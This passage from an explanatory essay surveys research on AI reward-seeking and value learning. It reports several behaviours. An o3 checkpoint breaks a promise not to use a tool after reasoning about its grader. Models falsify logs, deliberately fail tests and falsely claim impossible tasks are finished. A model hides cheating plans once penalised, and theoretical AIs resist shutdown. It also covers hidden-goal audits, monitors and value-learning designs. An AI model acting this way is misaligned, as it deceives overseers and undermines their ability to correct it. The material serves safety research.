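| **Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty** | 40% | 87% |
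| **Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished** | 24% | 9% |
| **Grader gap** | 16 points | 78 points |

In one run that the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. In a second experiment, where the model could falsify a report to a regulator, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

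The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a great deal. One explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward only finished tasks. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before seeing the documents, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length.

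### What the gap can't show

A model that shows a large gap might want approval for its own sake, or only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training that would change its goals. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as a grader is present, so the gap doesn't show which one the model has. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The difference would matter if the grader lost its power over the model, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to seek the grader's approval.

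The results also don't show how often the released version of o3 would break a promise, because OpenAI gave it safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The original gpt-oss-120b was released, though, and its 33-point gap suggests that safety training doesn't always remove the tendency. But that gap concerned how to write lists, and a programmer with no special interest in reward might reasonably give a code grader's style preferences more weight than those of a company's executives. This explanation is much weaker for the broken promises, since the leadership had demanded honesty and the model had made a promise.

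Training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers did not compare the models before and after this training on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it isn't a reward-seeker or that the method needs more adjustment. The upward trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Future models may also recognise the documents as false.

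### Models that write about their graders

Models sometimes mention graders in their written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked such reasoning through the same training of o3. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story a task presents. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased in both these tests and tests of ability, even in tasks where the model's reasoning had not become longer.

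Safety training had very different effects on different tasks. Here are the rates at the end of the training for ability and in the released model:

| | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty** | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| **Deliberately failing a test to avoid losing abilities** | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| **Claiming to have finished an impossible programming task** | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

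The first row looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Reasoning about oversight is rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's programming tool, though the two figures come from different models and aren't comparable.

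Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, has warned that people could lose control of AI systems trained by reward. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The work on o3 supports the second worry for one model at one stage of training, but it doesn't show how likely people are to lose control.

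Some critics think researchers read too much into what models write about graders. Turner lists four possible reasons a model might write that it should do something "to get higher reward": it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating the way people write about AI, wanting reward as a means to some other goal, or wanting reward itself. Only the last would count against his 2022 argument. Models also learn from human writing that students think about what examiners want, and a student who does this may still care about the subject.

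OpenAI's own results partly support these critics. In a test where o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned more about rewards as training went on, but its rate of bad actions ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests from MacDiarmid's work on this model and found no sign of the broader misbehaviour. They say that one can't simply read the model's reasons for bad actions from its written reasoning, partly because it had begun using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in senses of its own.

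The contrastive method answers part of the criticism because it measures what the model does rather than what it writes. Changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed how often it broke its promise, which should not have happened if thoughts about graders were only a figure of speech. However, the method can't distinguish Turner's third meaning from his fourth.

Checks of written reasoning can also miss cases where a model pursues the indicator. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So the models must sometimes have acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning the grader.

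### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for a hidden goal in a model's internal activity. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have such a goal and asked other people to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks, and it also exploited some others that appeared only in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its goal when asked.

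Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internal activity and its training data, and all three found that it was trying to please reward models. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence that talking to a model can fail to reveal a goal of this kind. It is weaker evidence for methods that examine internal activity, because the training data described the quirks in plain English.

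Developers now look for similar signs in the models they release. Højmark and colleagues cite the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with awareness of the grader during training tasks that were easy to exploit. The model's reward fell, so this activity was affecting what it did. But the model mainly dropped some habits of style and presentation that graders like, and the researchers saw no large increase in harmful behaviour. They also concluded that most of the awareness was a passive belief that someone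 would grade the work. On this evidence, Fable 5 took account of its grader, but its good behaviour didn't depend on doing so.

A newer kind of tool translates a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that trains two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a description, and the second learns to turn the description back into the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals.

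Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. They confirmed the findings by other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI investigators with the tool could sometimes identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Marks's three successful teams had been able to search that data.

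The descriptions are themselves an indicator. Training rewards them for allowing an accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand. They became more informative during training, according to the researchers' tests, but a description can contain enough information to recover the numbers and still mislead the reader.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of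 GPT-5.6 Sol.

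## Can an AI treat indicators as evidence instead of as the goal?

An AI whose goal is for people to smile has a reason to fake smiles. Several researchers have proposed giving an AI the underlying value as its goal, leaving it uncertain about that value, and letting it use smiles, survey answers and ratings as evidence. This AI would have no reason to fake the evidence, just as a doctor who wants a patient to recover has no reason to cool the thermometer.

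### A forced smile is not evidence

In an earlier example, people smile in 35% of their happy moments and 10% of their other moments, so a spontaneous smile raises the chance that someone is happy from 50% to 78%. Now suppose an AI knows that the person has taken a drug that makes everyone smile. The smile was certain either way, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{happy}\mid\text{smile, drug})=\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times1}=0.5.$$

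If the AI knows that the person took the drug, the smile leaves its estimate unchanged. If it thinks there is an even chance that the person took the drug, a smile raises the estimate only to 55%.

Suppose the AI can either give the person the drug, which leaves their chance of being happy at 50%, or keep them company, which raises it to 70%. An AI whose goal is smiles gives the drug, because the drug makes a smile certain and company produces one only about 28% of the time. An AI whose goal is happiness keeps the person company, because company gives the higher chance of happiness.

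This works only if the AI understands what the drug does. If it assumed every smile was spontaneous, it would expect the drug to raise its estimate to 78%, and would give the drug believing that it was helping.

### Dewey's value learners

The example above is about a fact, namely whether someone is happy. An AI can also be uncertain about what people value. Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* proposed giving an AI a set of possible utility functions, each of which scores every possible history of the world. The AI gives each function a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. It then chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

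$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible history of its actions and observations.

Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that people value feeling well and a 20% chance that they value looking cheerful. The drug scores 0 by the first standard and 10 by the second, while company scores 7 and 5. The drug's expected score is 2 and company's is 6.6, so the AI chooses company.

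*Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, compares value learning with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner rewarded when its owner says "friendly" tries to make the owner say it as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what the owner values, and as weaker evidence if it coaxed the owner into saying it. It may also do things it doesn't expect the owner to call friendly, if it predicts that the owner's values support them. That could make it better at giving unwelcome advice than a system that seeks praise, but also more willing to overrule people.

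Dewey's proposal is purely theoretical. It leaves designers to supply $P(U\mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence about people's values.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, which lets an agent fake its own observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) then proposed a design for an agent that would not use the box. He pointed out that he cared about his dogs' happiness even when he couldn't see them. He judged their happiness from his beliefs about where they were and what they were doing, so he had a reason to keep those beliefs accurate.

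Hibbard's agent first finds the model $q$ that best explains its history $h$. It then calculates its utility from what that model implies about the hidden state of the world:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of hidden states. In one of his two examples, the agent has to predict a yes-or-no variable that can change at random every fourth step. If it watches the variable, it predicts three steps out of four correctly and guesses the other, for an average score of 0.875. Using the delusion box hides the variable from the agent and lowers its average to 0.5.

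Both examples are tiny, and Hibbard offers no general proof. The agent avoids the box because it needs to keep observing, but an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world would not have that need. Designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, so a description such as "John Smith is healthy" may match nothing in the model it learns.

The design also does not stop an AI from changing people to make them easier to satisfy, the problem that led Hibbard to abandon his earlier proposal.

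### Learning from what people do

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a quantity $\theta$ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows $\theta$, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

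In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples, and $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples are worth $\theta p+(1-\theta)q$. The robot starts by treating every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is below 1/3. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 1/6, so it expects 90 staples to be worth 75 and 50 of each to be worth 50, and it makes staples. If the human makes one of each, the average estimate is 1/2, and 50 of each is the better choice.

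The human also has a reason to teach the robot. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each is worth 1. But making two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while making one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. A robot that assumes people always act for immediate benefit would misread that choice.

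The robot would learn nothing about $\theta$ by forcing the human to make two staples, just as the AI learned nothing about happiness from the forced smile. But the game assumes that the robot has the right description of how people's choices depend on what they want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition, the robot learned more from humans who chose their routes to teach it than from those who took the most rewarding route. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation needed to solve such games by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

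### Reading a stated reward as a clue

Designers often write an AI's reward themselves. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the AI should treat even this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes an engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Any penalty or bonus for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward contains no information about lava.

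Let $\tilde w$ be the weights in the written reward, $w$ the weights in the true one, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a path $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,E[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M]\big).$$

A designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in training, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at choosing such rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

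Suppose a clinic's engineers give an AI the goal "one point per smile" when the only way to get smiles is to treat patients well. "One point per happy patient" would have produced the same behaviour, so if a drug that forces smiles becomes available, the AI should seriously consider both as interpretations of what the engineers wanted.

The AI's next action depends on how it handles uncertainty. If lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximises average value will cross it to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward. On simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. In another test, two sensors had always given matching readings in training but gave conflicting readings for lava, and the robot headed for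 a target that both sensors detected.

The method did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The method also assumes that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the AI considers. A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this problem, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea.

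### When the AI can steer what it learns

In Dewey's formula, the evidence $h$ includes the AI's own actions. If designers choose the wrong rule $P(U\mid h)$, the AI may be able to pick which goal it "learns". *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes this as shifting the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when this is a problem for some types of agent.

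*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Banking offers a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother. Even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because the remaining 9 is more than the 1 from medicine.

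To prevent this, designers can make the goal depend only on facts about the environment $\mu$ that the agent cannot change:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The agent's actions can then reveal the goal but not alter it. One way to do this is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note contains no information about what people would have written.

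Armstrong and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on a grid of 12 squares. They defined the correct career as whatever the mother would say. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1.

| What the parents would say | Agent that can steer its learning | Agent that asks what the mother would have said |
|---|---|---|
| **Mother "banker", father "doctor"** | Visits the mother for an answer it already knows, then takes the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
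| **Both "doctor"** | Avoids asking and takes the money: −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| **Unknown, and they may disagree** | Asks the father because he is nearer: 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying, because the agent can predict the answer and avoids hearing it. But the fix has a serious drawback, which is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, even the definitions of "asking" and "parent". If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it.

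*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that designers may have less to specify than many researchers think, because people's values are connected. An AI that knows someone wants to avoid flu can infer that they value a flu vaccination. But an AI that mistook smiling for a basic value would draw many wrong conclusions from it.

### Values that may match nothing in the AI's model

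An AI may also have trouble identifying the things people care about. In *The Pointers Problem*, the researcher John Wentworth points out that people's values concern things they infer rather than things they see. For example, someone can want a stranger they will never meet to be happy, or want a smile to reflect real happiness.

Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want killings kept out of the news.

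"Happiness" is part of a person's model of the world, and even with better pictures, the AI's model may have nothing that corresponds to it. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses that person's model, it will make bad predictions, and if it uses its own, the goal may have no meaning.

Wentworth thinks many concepts do match something real. Any good model of the world will probably include trees, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Happiness may be a harder case, because an AI with a detailed model of the brain might find separate states for pleasure, contentment and relief, and the theories of wellbeing discussed earlier disagree about which of them matter.

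One reader suggested that the AI should learn how people would want it to handle these cases, since people often revise their concepts when they learn more. Another expected an advanced AI to work out the right concept from ordinary English. Language models have made this more plausible, but developers still have to get them to act on the concept.

### When the AI stops learning

An AI that is uncertain about people's values has a reason to accept correction. Suppose it considers three goals equally likely. Pursuing the right one scores 10 and pursuing a wrong one scores 0, so a guess scores 3.3 on average. If people would score 7 without the AI, it should let them shut it down.

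*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes how the AI would prefer to study people until it knows which goal is right and then score 10 itself. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain about the goal.

That might be acceptable if the AI learned the right goal, but the right goal may not be among those it considers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour but not about the paperclips, so protests can change only the colour. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* warns that a simple AI of this kind would average over its uncertainty and go ahead, and that a very advanced one might take its programmers apart to learn what they want.

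Defenders of these designs reply that nobody should expect a rational system to defer forever to people who know less than it does about what they want. Paul Christiano has pointed out that uncertainty alone does not keep an AI correctable once it has learned all it can, so designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to find, and had hoped that a correctable AI would make it unnecessary.

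*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility, which gives an AI a reason to keep learning for longer. But if the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that its goal is wrong, and that the mistake would lose 10 units of utility, it can expect to gain at most 0.5 units from more learning. If the delay would lose 1 unit, it will stop learning. An AI that is almost certain it is right about paperclips will stop very early.

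### What developers do with current models

Approval training uses people's ratings as evidence of what they prefer, but then makes the reward model's score a target. Several methods are meant to weaken the incentive to game that score.

One approach is to prevent an action from influencing the feedback it receives. In 2020 Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind proposed "decoupled approval", in which the AI picks two actions independently, carries out one and receives feedback on the other. Suppose an honest action deserves 1 point, tampering deserves 0, and carrying out the tampering adds 5 points to whatever feedback arrives. Ordinary training gives tampering 5 points and honesty 1. Under decoupled approval, an AI that tampers 20% of the time adds an average of 1 point to the feedback on either action, so honesty averages 2 points and tampering averages 1.

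The method worked in a simulated world where agents could tamper with the objects that recorded their feedback. It would fail if the AI could tamper selectively, adding points only to feedback about tampering. A simpler way to separate feedback from action is to keep a model's own grades out of its reward, as in the self-grading experiment described earlier.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related method on language models in 2025. They rewarded each step according to how promising it looked to an overseer, without counting its later effects on reward. In one task, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, but the new method did not. The method doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattery, and it may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand.

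Developers can also combine several measures. Suppose three indicators are each three times as likely to appear when a person is happy as when they are not. Starting from even odds, seeing all three raises the chance that the person is happy to 96% if the indicators are independent, but only to 75% if they all repeat the same information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which a designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and a robot combines them as evidence of one true reward. The method makes a similar assumption of independence.

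In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues found that training against several reward models greatly reduced over-optimisation when the training used the lowest score or penalised disagreement between the models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that using several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made the same mistake.

Another approach is to wait for the outcome before rating an AI's advice. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using ratings from simulated users who had seen how the purchase turned out. In a study with real people, these chatbots helped users reach their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. But the outcomes in training were simulated, and the results of many real decisions take years to appear.

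Developers can also keep some checks out of training. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model during training for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide the plans and went on cheating. Even a check used only for testing can fail if developers use it repeatedly. If it misses 10% of models that pursue the indicator, and developers train ten such models and keep any that pass, there is a 65% chance that at least one will get through.

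Finally, developers can train models on written explanations of what they want. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that mostly gives reasons for the behaviour it wants, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and not to flatter them or encourage unhealthy reliance. Claude uses the document to write training examples and to rank possible answers. Reasons may help a model in situations that its training examples don't cover. Inverse reward design similarly uses the context in which a reward was written. But a model can learn to produce answers that only look faithful to the document.

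There is some evidence that training on written principles changes behaviour. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to read and reason about principles against secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests, its rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness explained part of the drop.
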